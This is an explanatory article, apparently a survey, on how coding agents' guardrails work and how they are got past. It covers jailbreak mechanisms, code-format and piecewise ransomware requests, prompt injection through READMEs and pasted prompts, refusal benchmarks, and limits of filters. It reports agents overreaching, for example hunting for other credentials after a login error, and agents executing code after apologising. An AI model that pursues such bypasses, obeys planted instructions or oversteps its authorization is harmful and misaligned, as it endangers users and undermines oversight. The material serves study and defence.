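# How coding agents are talked past their safety restrictions, and what tool permissions can do about it

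## Coding agents and the restrictions placed on them

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files and run commands over many steps. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Programmers use them from a terminal, a code editor or a web page, for jobs ranging from answering a question about one file to reworking a large program.

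These agents can change things on a real computer, and the code they write can itself be harmful. Their developers therefore add guardrails, which are measures meant to stop an agent from producing or doing something forbidden. Some guardrails are dispositions the model acquired in training, while others are limits the operating system imposes on a program regardless of what its author intended. The difference matters because a model that declines a harmful request in conversation will often carry out the same request when it is presented as programming work, leaving the software around the model as the only protection.

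That software is the harness. It passes text to the model and carries out the model's tool calls, which are requests for actions such as editing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as a harness that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. The model only produces text, so nothing changes on the user's machine until the harness acts on that text.

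### A failing test, from request to repair

Anthropic's documentation of its agent loop uses the sample task "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file that, judging by its name, contains login code. The request is harmless, and an agent may need to call the model only four times to complete it, but almost every kind of guardrail could act during that process.

The harness sends the model more than the user's request. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that Codex assembles a list of messages, each with a role that determines its priority. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The input includes definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox, standing instructions from the user and the project, and the name of the current folder, and it ends with the user's request. The instructions that a developer places ahead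 of the user's words, usually called the system prompt, are the earliest guardrail. A developer can use them to tell the model to decline certain work or to ask before deleting anything, but they work only to the extent that the model follows them. Codex's message about the sandbox is also only text, and the sandbox itself would still be enforced without it.

The model then responds, and at this point it can refuse. A refusal comes from the model itself, which learned in training to decline some requests. The broken login test gives it no reason to refuse. If the user had asked for a program to steal passwords, the model might have declined, and Claude Code would have logged "refusal" as the reason the model stopped.

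A misuse classifier, a separate model that checks requests or replies and can block those it classifies as dangerous, can act at the same point. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, some of them specially trained for the job, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*. The response to a flagged request or reply varies. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes automatic blocking. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* listed refusal training and classifiers as separate safeguards, with the classifiers sending high-risk traffic to a model less capable at hacking. For the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may temporarily limit access while it reviews the activity.

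A classifier can block a harmless item, which is a false alarm, or let a harmful one through, which is a miss. Repairs to login code use much of the same vocabulary as attacks on it, so a false alarm is possible in this session. One remedy is vetted access, which places fewer restrictions on users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

If nothing blocks the request, the model's first tool call is to run `npm test`, the command that starts the project's tests. Before running it, the harness checks its permission rules, which allow a kind of tool call, deny it or require approval. If approval is required, the user sees an approval prompt. The sample prompt in Anthropic's permissions documentation shows the command, the description "Run the test suite" and a question about whether to proceed. The user can choose yes once, yes for all such commands in future, or no.

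Claude Code users now see that prompt less often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, announced that on most individual and team plans a classifier would review tool calls instead, blocking those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. This classifier checks whether the user authorised a particular action, unlike a misuse classifier, which looks for dangerous requests.

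Permission rules have little control over `npm test` once it is running. The command starts other programs, and a test file can contain any code. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, explains that permission rules govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start. A sandbox controls running processes by limiting the files and networks they can reach, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces those limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default lets commands on a user's own machine write only in the current project and gives them no network access. Claude Code has a comparable sandbox, which users have to switch on. According to Anthropic's documentation, it covers shell commands and everything they start, but not Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which only permission rules control.

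The harness appends the test output, which shows three failures, to the growing prompt and queries the model again. The model makes tool calls to read auth.ts and its test file, then to edit auth.ts, then to rerun the tests, and every call passes through the same checks. Each result also adds new text to the prompt, some of which the user may never have seen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans tool results at this point and attaches a warning when something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

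When the harness blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the call's output. It then typically tries another approach or reports that it is stuck. So the block usually stops only that action, and the agent keeps running.

When a long session nears the limit of how much text the model can take in, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. The summary may omit instructions the user gave early on, such as "don't touch the database." A deny rule isn't lost this way because it is stored in a settings file, outside the conversation.

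Finally, the model produces a message with no tool call: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." This ends the loop and returns control to the user. Bolin points out that the main output of such an agent is often the code it has written or changed on the machine. A check on the closing message alone would not examine that code.

### Restrictions on text and restrictions on action

A content restriction applies to the text of the request, the reply or the code, while an action restriction limits what the agent can do, regardless of that text. The guardrails in the auth.ts session divide as follows.

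| Guardrail | When it acts | What it relies on | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Before the model responds | The model following written instructions | Content |
| Refusal | As the model responds | The model recognising harm | Content |
| Misuse classifier | On requests or replies | A separate model recognising harm | Content |
| Permission rule | Before a tool call runs | A match between the call and a setting | Action |
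| Approval prompt | Before a tool call runs | A person's yes or no | Action |
| Sandbox | While a command runs | Fixed limits on files and networks | Action |

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation. Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's May 2026 account of its work on agent security, explains that because models are probabilistic, training, system prompts and classifiers affect what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it could do. OpenAI further divides the limits on actions into a sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, and an approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask.

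Some restrictions are less clearly restrictions on actions than others. A permission rule for shell commands matches the text of the command, and Anthropic cautions that such a rule covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. The classifier in auto mode stops actions, but it decides by reading the user's messages and the proposed call, so it can misjudge them. Approval prompts work only if someone reads them. The sandbox is the clearest case of an action restriction because its limits do not depend on wording.

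A content restriction works only if it recognises harm in the words or code in front of it. A sandbox can prevent some harm without recognising it. For example, a program with no route to the network cannot send passwords to a stranger, whether it was written maliciously or by mistake. But a sandbox does not check what the files inside it contain. An agent can write a malicious program in the project folder without crossing the sandbox's boundaries, and the user can then copy it elsewhere, so only a content restriction can stop the agent from producing it.

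### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's May 2026 account sorts the risks by where the harm originates. One category is user misuse, in which a person directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness, such as writing a program that steals other people's passwords. A jailbreak is a way for a user to get output or actions that the guardrails are meant to block. Misuse also includes cases that involve no jailbreak, such as when someone orders a destructive command without understanding it.

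Model misbehaviour covers harmful actions that nobody asked for. It is called overreach when the agent takes such an action while pursuing its task. Anthropic's account of auto mode gives an example adapted from its internal incident log, in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking the user. Researchers more often call this "overeagerness". Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, define it as surprising and sometimes reckless action, beyond what a reasonable user would expect, in pursuit of that user's goals. They distinguish it from scheming and sabotage, in which the model works towards goals that diverge from the user's.

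*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats the problem as one of authorization. Users rarely list everything that is off limits, so the agent has to infer the scope of its job, and it can do the job competently while causing damage the user never authorized. Anthropic distinguishes this from honest mistakes, such as deleting something shared in the belief that it was a test copy, but the two look much alike to the user and both count as overreach. Anthropic observes that more capable models misread situations less often but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

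The remaining source is the external attacker, who reaches the agent through its tools, files or network connections. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in the README file of a public code repository, and an agent that opens the file to look for setup notes may treat them as part of its job. Anthropic's category also includes conventional attacks on the software that runs the agent, which don't involve persuading the model. The software developer Simon Willison separates accidental damage from prompt injection in much the same way, and worries more about prompt injection.

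A real case can fall into more than one category. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague what looked like a routine prompt to run. Its setup steps included an instruction to send credentials to an outside address. The colleague pasted the prompt in. The instruction came from an attacker, but it reached the model as the user's own request, so a classifier checking for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect.

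Which guardrails help also depends on the source of harm. On a personal machine, the user sets most of the permission rules and decides whether the sandbox is on. Those settings can protect the user from overreach and prompt injection, but they are a weak defence against the user, who can change them. Employers have more control, since people using Claude Code cannot lift a deny rule that an administrator has imposed, according to a guide from the University of Vermont. The main defences against a determined individual who wants malicious code are refusals and misuse classifiers, which the AI company controls.

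### Refusing malicious work and writing secure code

Reports on the "security" of coding agents often conflate two largely unrelated properties: whether a model declines to write malicious software, and whether the code it writes for legitimate purposes contains accidental flaws that an attacker could exploit.

Writing secure code is different from refusing harmful requests. In the auth.ts task, an agent might make all three tests pass with a change that also lets anyone log in with an empty password. That would be a serious vulnerability, but the agent would have had no reason to refuse the task. A model could also write a password stealer with no exploitable bugs. That code would be secure in the narrow sense, but the model should have refused to write it.

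Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, distinguish refusal tests from vulnerability tests. A refusal test addresses deliberate misuse by presenting requests with explicit malicious intent and recording whether the model declines or complies. A vulnerability test looks for inadvertent errors by giving the model routine programming tasks and auditing the resulting code for known classes of weakness. Many benchmarks described as tests of code security measure only accidental flaws, so a good score on one of them is no evidence that a model will refuse a request for malware.

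Tests of refusal commonly report either the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the agent agrees to carry out, or the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that end in a result judged harmful. The two can differ because an agent may agree to a request and then write a program that does not work.

Even among refusal tests, the form of the request matters. Young and Moody distinguish asking a model to explain how a keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types) works from asking it to write one. The second request produces a program someone can run rather than information about a harmful topic. They argue that a single refusal rate for both kinds of request mixes two distinct behaviours, because coding models treat the requests differently.

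## How models are trained to refuse, and where requests for code slip through

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing and code to predict what comes next. The result, called a base model, will continue a half-written password stealer as readily as a half-written recipe. The model learns to refuse later, through a much smaller amount of further training. Which requests it declines depends heavily on the examples in that later training, and there are signs that few of them involved programming.

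### Learning from examples and preferences

Developers usually start by training the model to imitate demonstrations, which are requests paired with good replies written by people or by other models. Most of the replies are helpful answers, but the replies to harmful requests are refusals.

Preferences add finer guidance. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one. If the request is to repair login code, the better reply is the one with a working repair. If the request is for a program that steals passwords, it is the one that declines. The developer then trains a separate reward model to predict these choices by giving each reply a score, r. In the standard formulation, the probability that reply A beats reply B is

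P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of three points gives about 95%.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The quantity that the training maximises is the score minus a penalty:

r(reply) − β × (divergence of the new model from the old one)

The penalty, scaled by β, stops the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. It also favours the smallest change in the model's behaviour that earns the score.

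In this form of training, the model learns to refuse from examples, not from a rule such as "do not write malware", and further training on examples without refusals can weaken that tendency. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) tested 70 models on harmful programming requests. Two of them, Dolphin and OpenHermes, came from outside groups that had trained openly released models further on examples with the refusals removed. Most models made this way gave more harmful answers than the models they came from, but they still sometimes added a warning or offered a harmless alternative. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that some of the original training survived, or that the groups' filtering missed some refusals.

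Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite earlier work by Bai and colleagues, who found that making harmlessness a training goal reduced models' helpfulness. The maker of a coding agent can't just train it to refuse more often, because it may start to refuse ordinary repairs to login code.

### Two older explanations of the gaps

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks still worked on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 despite extensive safety training. The first is competing objectives. The model is trained to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a user can word a request so that safety conflicts with the other two. The second is mismatched generalisation. The base model learned from far more varied text than the safety training covered, so a request in an obscure encoding may be readable to the model but unlike anything it learned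 to refuse.

Jailbreaks built on these ideas succeeded on every request in a set drawn from the developers' own safety evaluations. Wei and colleagues argued that bigger models would not solve the problem, because a bigger model understands more kinds of input, so safety training has more to cover.

Safety training seems to include few examples of harmful coding requests. In one large exercise, Ganguli and colleagues had 324 people try to provoke dialogue models into behaving badly. Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that these attempts were mostly ordinary prose about topics such as discrimination, hate speech and violence, and had little to do with software. Later results also fit this explanation. Young and Moody's review of refusal tests describes MOCHA, a 2025 collection of malicious coding requests. Further training on part of the collection raised models' refusal rates by up to 36% on similar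 requests and up to 32.4% on outside tests, while scores on two ordinary coding benchmarks held up. Those are best cases, but they suggest that a shortage of relevant examples accounts for some of the gap in refusals.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at where in a reply the training takes hold. They compared chat models with the base models they came from, using harmful requests paired with complete harmful replies. At each position k in a reply, they gave both models the request and everything before position k, then compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to each possible next word. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are often fragments of words.) Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

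D(k) = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

P(w) is the trained model's probability for the word w at that position, Q(w) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. As an invented example, suppose a reply could open only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and training had raised the probability of "Sorry" from 0.1 to 0.9. The divergence at the first word would be 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the two models made identical predictions for the tenth word, the divergence there would be zero.

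The real measurements had roughly that shape, high over the first few words and much lower afterwards. Safety training had mainly taught the models to open with a refusal. Once a harmful reply was under way, the trained model tended to continue it much as the base model would. Similarly, a base model with no safety training mostly declined when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal. Qi and colleagues had some success training models on replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. This extended the effect of safety training deeper into the reply and made several kinds of jailbreak less effective.

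Those measurements come from the Llama 2 and Gemma chat models, and developers have since changed their methods. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI taught its reasoning models the text of its safety policies and trained them to work through the relevant parts before answering. Such a model generates a lot of text before it starts its reply, so the reply's opening words should matter less than they did in 2024.

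An agent's reply may not show whether it refused. Ba, Li and Li (2026) warn that an agent can apologise, decline and still execute the code. *CIBER*, their security test for agents that write and run code, therefore includes inspecting the computer afterwards to see what happened.

### Code or prose

In published tests that asked agents to run dangerous operations, requests got through less easily as code than as prose. We would expect the opposite if safety training covered prose better than code.

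*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave agents the same operations in several forms. It covered 25 risky scenarios, such as deleting a sensitive system file, with 30 short Python snippets for each. Most of these were also translated into Bash, the language of the command line. Every snippet was then described in prose twice, once as a brief summary of what the program should do and once as a detailed account of its steps, for 4,050 test cases in total. The agents worked inside disposable containers, and scripts checked the outcome afterwards, such as whether the file was gone.

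Agents refused less often, and produced the harmful result more often, when a request described the operation in prose instead of code. Detailed descriptions succeeded more often than brief summaries. Guo and colleagues think that because the agent has to interpret the prose first, it misses the danger, then writes and runs the dangerous code itself. They also found that putting a persuasive preamble before the code made some agents refuse more often, apparently because it looked like an attempt to get round the rules.

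Two features of the test limit what it shows about misuse. Guo and colleagues plot the breakdown by form for only one agent, GPT-4 in the ReAct harness. Many of the 25 scenarios also involve programs that are faulty but show no sign of malice, such as one that seeds its random numbers badly. Agents rarely refused those, and a user who asked for one might not have known anything was wrong. Agents more often refused operations that would visibly damage the operating system or its files.

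*CIBER*, from February 2026, reuses RedCode's scenarios with six models and many more runs, 54,000 in the comparison of forms. It delivers each operation through four kinds of attack: a direct request from the user, instructions planted in tool results, an invented conversation history in which the agent has already complied, and a trigger hidden in the system prompt. Ba and colleagues emphasise averages across all four, but the figures for direct requests are closer to the case of a user who wants something harmful.

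| Form of the request | Attack success, all four attacks | Refusals, all four attacks | Attack success, direct requests | Refusals, direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step description of code | 62.5% | 8.4% | 75.5% | 10.7% |
| Plain instruction | 55.6% | 11.1% | 59.0% | 13.8% |
| Code snippet | 48.4% | 14.0% | 54.1% | 21.9% |

The order is the same in both sets of figures and agrees with RedCode, but it is less clear that trained refusal produces it. Ba and colleagues ran three of the models in OpenCodeInterpreter, a harness that scans code for forbidden constructions before running it, and three in OpenInterpreter, which has no such filter. In OpenCodeInterpreter, about 37.5% of direct requests written as snippets ended in refusal, against 14.6% of those written as descriptions. If those are averages over its three models, the three in OpenInterpreter must have refused about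 6% of snippets and 7% of descriptions, which is practically no difference. Most of the gap in refusals would then come from a syntax filter, which finds nothing to match in a plain English description.

The harness can affect how often a model refuses. In a control run that sent plain instructions as direct requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 4.1% of the time in OpenInterpreter and 15.9% in OpenCodeInterpreter.

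Ba and colleagues also wrapped the direct requests in short templates, using a commanding tone for prose and a debugging context for code, so the comparison between forms partly reflects the templates. Two of the six models did not follow the pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo was most vulnerable to snippets, with an attack success rate of 90.0%. GPT-5-mini refused snippets less often than plain instructions, perhaps because it tended to rewrite the harmful code into something safe instead of declining. GPT-5-mini, the newest model in either test, is now more than a year old.

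A separate part of RedCode contains 160 requests for malware, covering eight families. Each is the outline of a function, with a comment describing what the finished code should do. GPT-4 refused 13.8% of them, GPT-4o 19.4% and DeepSeek Coder 11.3%. According to Guo and colleagues, most of the models they tested had rejected malware requests in earlier benchmarks that used ordinary prose. They suggest that safety training covers code formats less well, and that the detail in each outline may also have made the models more likely to comply. They did not test the same 160 requests in prose, so their comparison relies on other people's tests.

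Some models still refused most requests in this format. Claude Opus refused 98.9% of the outlines and GPT-3.5 refused 87.5%. Guo and colleagues then placed the models in a simple agent loop, where each could compile its code, see a judge's score and try again. Claude Opus's refusal rate barely changed, at 96.9%, while GPT-3.5's fell to 30.6%. JAWS-Bench later examined this weakening inside whole code projects.

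*RMCBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast within a single study of 11 models. The models refused 40.36% of requests that described malicious code in words, but only 11.52% of requests to complete or translate existing malicious code. These requests differ in task as well as format, since translating a program requires less invention than writing one.

These results may differ because some tests gave models finished code and others gave them code to complete. The snippets in RedCode's execution test and in CIBER are finished, so the dangerous operation is visible. An outline or a partial program is unfinished, and models are heavily trained to complete code. This is a guess, because none of these tests varied completeness separately from format.

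### An explanation or a working program

A request in ordinary English can ask for either an explanation or a program. Young and Moody report in their May 2026 review that thirteen models specialised for coding refused nearly all harmful requests for information. The same models refused matched requests for working code less often, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model.

A model at the bottom of that range treats the two requests almost alike, while one at the top would often write a malicious program that it had refused to explain. The figures come from an unpublished study by the same two researchers, and the review does not name the models or give their individual results.

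More is public about the requests used in the comparison. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models classify 3,133 requests from four public collections, by majority vote, as asking for software or for knowledge. After further checks, the bank held 1,554 requests for code and 388 for knowledge. All 388 knowledge requests came from AdvBench, a general set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 and many studies have reused. It covers fraud, weapons and disinformation as well as malware.

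This could inflate the gap. When AdvBench appeared, models with safety training already refused nearly all of its plain requests, and developers have since had three years to train on similar ones. A model might refuse a question about weapons and accept a request for spyware because the topics differ or because the first request is more familiar, regardless of whether the user wanted code. Drawing both kinds of request from AdvBench, as Young and Moody intended, partly solves this problem but leaves only 129 requests for code.

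In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) extended the sorting to 6,675 requests from eight collections and found 4,748 requests for code and 1,923 for knowledge. They argue that a coding model should meet a higher standard of refusal than a chat assistant, because a single lapse can produce a program that runs as written. They labeled only the requests, not models' replies, so the paper does not test whether coding models meet that standard.

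Its main result is that the labels stay mostly the same when the judges change. A new panel of models agreed with the old one on 94.45% of the 3,133 requests that both had sorted. Young and Moody say the panels had no judge in common, but Qwen3-Coder-Next appears on both lists, so only four of the five judges changed. The agreement is still high enough to show that language models can reliably tell a request for a program from a request for an explanation. Both panels consisted of models, so whether people would sort the requests the same way is untested.

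### What counts as a refusal

Replies are harder to sort than requests, because many are neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Al-Kaswan and colleagues therefore used four labels when they tested 70 models on Hammurabi's Code, their collection of 509 requests about malware, copyright infringement and other harmful or unfair uses of software. They labeled each reply as a refusal, harmless information, an answer with a warning, or a direct answer. They counted only the last two as harmful, reasoning that a user can ignore a warning.

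With these labels, Google's Gemma 2 models were the safest of the 70, with the smallest shares of direct answers. They very rarely refused and usually replied with harmless information. Gemini Flash and the Llama 2 models behaved similarly. A test that counted every reply except a refusal as harmful would move Gemma 2 from the top of the ranking to somewhere near the bottom. The first Gemma models refused more often than Gemma 2 but also gave more harmful information, so the same test would wrongly show safety declining from the first generation to the second.

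Newer training makes this mistake more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI began to train models to give the most helpful answer that stays within its safety policy, rather than simply choose between answering and refusing. A reply that succeeds at this is not a refusal.

Hammurabi's Code measures only whether a model is willing to comply, so malware that doesn't work scores the same as malware that does. Al-Kaswan and colleagues left out models costing more than $1.60 per million tokens. They also counted a reply as harmless when a separate filter at Google or OpenAI appeared to have cut it off, so some scores partly reflect those filters rather than the models' own refusals. In this sample, models specialised for code did no better than general ones, with the three tested ranking 20th, 49th and 62nd.

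For Hammurabi's Code, three of the researchers independently labelled 1,000 replies, with an agreement score of 0.95, where 1 is complete agreement. They then trained a classifier on those labels to handle the rest. It matched the human labels somewhat less well, at about 0.82 on a related scale.

Many other tests use a language model as the judge, and some judges match human experts better than others. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on a new collection called MalwareBench and compared three judge models with experts on 300 replies. According to the review by Young and Moody, GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B each agreed less than 70% of the time.

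Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. In their prompt-bank paper, Young and Moody cite a study by Movva and colleagues in which GPT-4's safety ratings of conversations had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for the median human annotator.

A judge model's own refusal training can also interfere with its labeling. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues tried using language models to label replies, some, including Gemma 2, declined to classify anything containing illicit material. In *Code as a Weapon*, the service running one of the five judges blocked 123 of the 6,675 requests on policy grounds.

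Researchers can at least report how well their judges agree. The statistic that Young and Moody recommend is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck among three or more judges:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of judges who agree, averaged over all items, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often the judges use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For sorting requests into code and knowledge, the original panel had a kappa of 0.876, and the later panel had a kappa of 0.767 on the larger set.

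Kappa can mislead when nearly every item belongs to one category. If judges apply a label 99% of the time, chance produces agreement on about 98% of pairs, so judges who agree on 98% get a kappa of roughly zero. Young and Moody had this problem with four of their eight collections, which consist almost entirely of requests for code, and they advise reporting raw agreement alongside kappa.

None of the thirteen collections in their review reports this kind of statistic for its refusal labels. Some replace judges with scripts that check what happened on the machine, which avoids the problem for actions but not for written refusals. Hammurabi's Code, which is not among the thirteen, shows that human agreement on replies can be measured.

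The thirteen collections would measure different things even if the judges were perfect. They range from 100 to 12,662 requests. Some state the harmful purpose outright, some disguise it, and some spread it over several messages. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,377 ordinary programming requests that people checked were harmless, and tests whether a model's answer includes the address of a known scam site. Seven models included one between 12.9% and 47.3% of the time. A high refusal rate on this benchmark would be a bad sign, because each refusal would be a false alarm.

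| Test | What the model receives | What counts against it | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode, running code | Risky operations as code or prose, including ordinary bugs | The operation takes effect | Scripts that inspect the machine |
| RedCode, writing malware | Function outlines with comments | It writes the malicious code | GPT-4, a compiler and antivirus software |
| CIBER | RedCode's operations, through four kinds of attack | The operation takes effect | Scripts that inspect the machine |
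| MalwareBench | 320 malware requests, plain and in disguise | It complies | Language models |
| Hammurabi's Code | Plain requests about malware, copyright and other misuse | It answers, with or without a warning | A classifier trained on human labels |
| Scam2Prompt | Harmless programming requests | The code contains a scam address | Lists of known malicious sites |

Young and Moody point out that a model could refuse 80% of the requests in both MalwareBench and CySecBench, a large machine-written collection, without behaving the same way on both. Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, as long as the judge makes similar errors on both sides. The models in MalwareBench refused an average of 60.93% of its 320 requests in plain form and 39.92% after Li and colleagues disguised them with eleven known jailbreak methods. A different judge might well have changed both figures, but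 the plain and disguised requests asked for the same malware.

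## Why the text of a program does not show its purpose

Refusal tests mostly use requests already labelled as malicious. Much of the code attackers need has no such label, because honest programmers need it too.

A backup tool might run a routine that encrypts every file in a folder of copies with a key and deletes the unencrypted versions, so that a thief who steals the disk cannot read them. The same routine could serve in ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that an extortionist can demand payment for the key. The two uses differ in whether the owner of the files has the key and agreed to the encryption, and neither fact is in the code. The routine receives the key as an input and works the same way whoever supplied it.

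Seeing more of the program does not always reveal its purpose. Suppose it encrypts files with a public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can restore them. That looks suspicious, because the machine running the program cannot decrypt the files itself. But a company might encrypt its backups this way and keep the private key in its IT department, so that an intruder on an employee's laptop cannot read old files. Whether the arrangement is sensible or criminal depends on whose key it is, and the public key in a settings file does not identify its owner. A message demanding payment is more revealing because it has few honest uses, but an extortionist can write one without a coding agent.

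### Judging a request without knowing its purpose

Security specialists call such code dual use because it helps both defenders and attackers. A model that cannot tell whether it is helping a defender or an attacker may rely on the purpose the user claims. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, from the AI security company Irregular, describes two requests for the same actions, including extracting secrets from a cloud system and deleting its audit logs. Three leading models refused one request and complied with the other because the stated intent differed.

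Users can easily invent a purpose, so Irregular proposes ignoring the stated purpose and rating the technical content of a request instead. The ratings cover how much of an attack the reply would carry out, how much harm could follow if the user were an attacker, how much expertise the reply demonstrates, how much it would help a defender, and how often honest users make such requests. A developer can then base a policy on these ratings. One strict policy that Irregular sketches allows only requests with low risk and at least a moderate benefit to defenders. It would rule out the cloud request whatever reason the user gave, because experts rated that request as moderately risky and of limited defensive use.

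The strict policy would probably refuse the folder routine as well, because Irregular's risk rating assumes an attacker, and encrypting someone's files without their consent can do a lot of damage. A looser policy would allow the routine because honest users often want it. Both policies treat the backup developer and the extortionist alike, so choosing between them means choosing how many honest users to turn away in order to hinder attackers. Irregular warns that the strict policy would block many legitimate requests.

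### Rice's theorem and the limits of program analysis

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that limits what any analysis of code can achieve, however thorough.

Rice's theorem is about semantic properties, which describe what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever deletes a file. Whether its text contains the word "delete" is a syntactic property, which a simple search can check. A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property.

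Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied this to filters on language models. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A filter that judges programs by meaning has to decide whether a program's behaviour belongs to a permitted set.
2. The permitted set is non-trivial, because the developer wants to allow some behaviour and block the rest.
3. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide this correctly for every program.
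4. So every such filter will be wrong about some programs, or will fail to give an answer.

The third premise follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose there were a perfect checker for the property "encrypts the user's folder". For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q in isolation, discards whatever Q produces, and then encrypts the folder. The new program encrypts the folder exactly when Q finishes, so the checker's answer would show whether Q finishes. No procedure can do that for every Q, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

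The theorem leaves plenty of room for useful analysis because it concerns a single procedure that must be right about every program, including programs written to defeat it. Most code is not written to defeat analysis, and a competent programmer can quickly see what the folder routine does. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and take inputs of limited length. They cite malware detection as evidence that the practical problem is still hard, particularly when the programs' writers are trying to avoid detection.

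Designers can also choose which kind of error a checker makes. It can reject every program it cannot prove harmless, which stops all the harmful ones but also some harmless ones. Or it can reject only the programs it can prove harmful, which lets some harmful ones through. Compilers take the cautious approach when they warn that a variable may not have a value yet.

A more serious difficulty for a coding agent, which Rice's theorem does not cover, is that a program's purpose is not a property of its behaviour. Two programs that behave identically on every input have the same semantic properties, and the backup developer's routine and the extortionist's may be identical files. Even the perfect checker that Rice showed to be impossible would give the same answer for both, so better analysis of the program cannot recover its purpose.

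### Disguised text and harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues make another argument, about filters that read only a model's output, that does not assume computers with unlimited memory. They argue that encrypting forbidden text does not make it permissible if the recipient can decrypt it, because the content survives. They also assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user specifies, and that the filter cannot determine which transformations the user can reverse. For any permitted text, some transformation would produce it from a forbidden one. The filter therefore cannot establish with certainty that a reply is harmless, and a filter that requires certainty must block everything or allow everything.

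This proof depends mostly on requiring certainty. By that standard a soup recipe is suspect, since a suitable codebook would turn it into ransomware. But the codebook would have to contain nearly all of the ransomware, so anyone who had it would not need the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually can't tailor a transformation to the reply in advance and would use a general one, such as encryption. The result would normally look like gibberish, which a company could block, though this would inconvenience users who work with encoded data.

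The proof also does not cover a filter that reads the request together with the reply, because the request would reveal the transformation. Glukhov and colleagues respond that the filter must then judge the instructions in the request by what they do, so Rice's theorem applies again.

Their assumption about the model was doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They expected tools for running code to make up for this, and coding agents now routinely have such tools.

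For programming, Glukhov and colleagues' argument about combining parts is more persuasive, because the user doesn't need to disguise anything. A user can ask for several harmless functions in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Their example is ransomware, whose individual functions can each be benign, and the folder routine would be one of them. A filter that examines replies one at a time could judge every function correctly and still fail to prevent the program, which would exist as a whole only on the user's machine.

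Even if a filter permits only two different replies, a user could in principle let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and extract a forbidden text bit by bit over many conversations. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that an output filter can guarantee against this only if it permits a single reply, which would make the model useless. Their conclusion assumes, however, that nothing blocks the user's requests.

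How much an attacker gains from combining parts depends on what the attacker already knows. Every letter of the alphabet is a permitted part, but letters don't help someone who doesn't know what to spell. Glukhov and colleagues make this point themselves, and say that the practical risk must be judged case by case. A skilled programmer who can already design the whole program saves some typing. A novice gains more, but has to find out which parts to ask for, possibly from the model. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, examines the novice's case with eight attack tasks broken into harmless steps.

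### Filters with less computing power than the model

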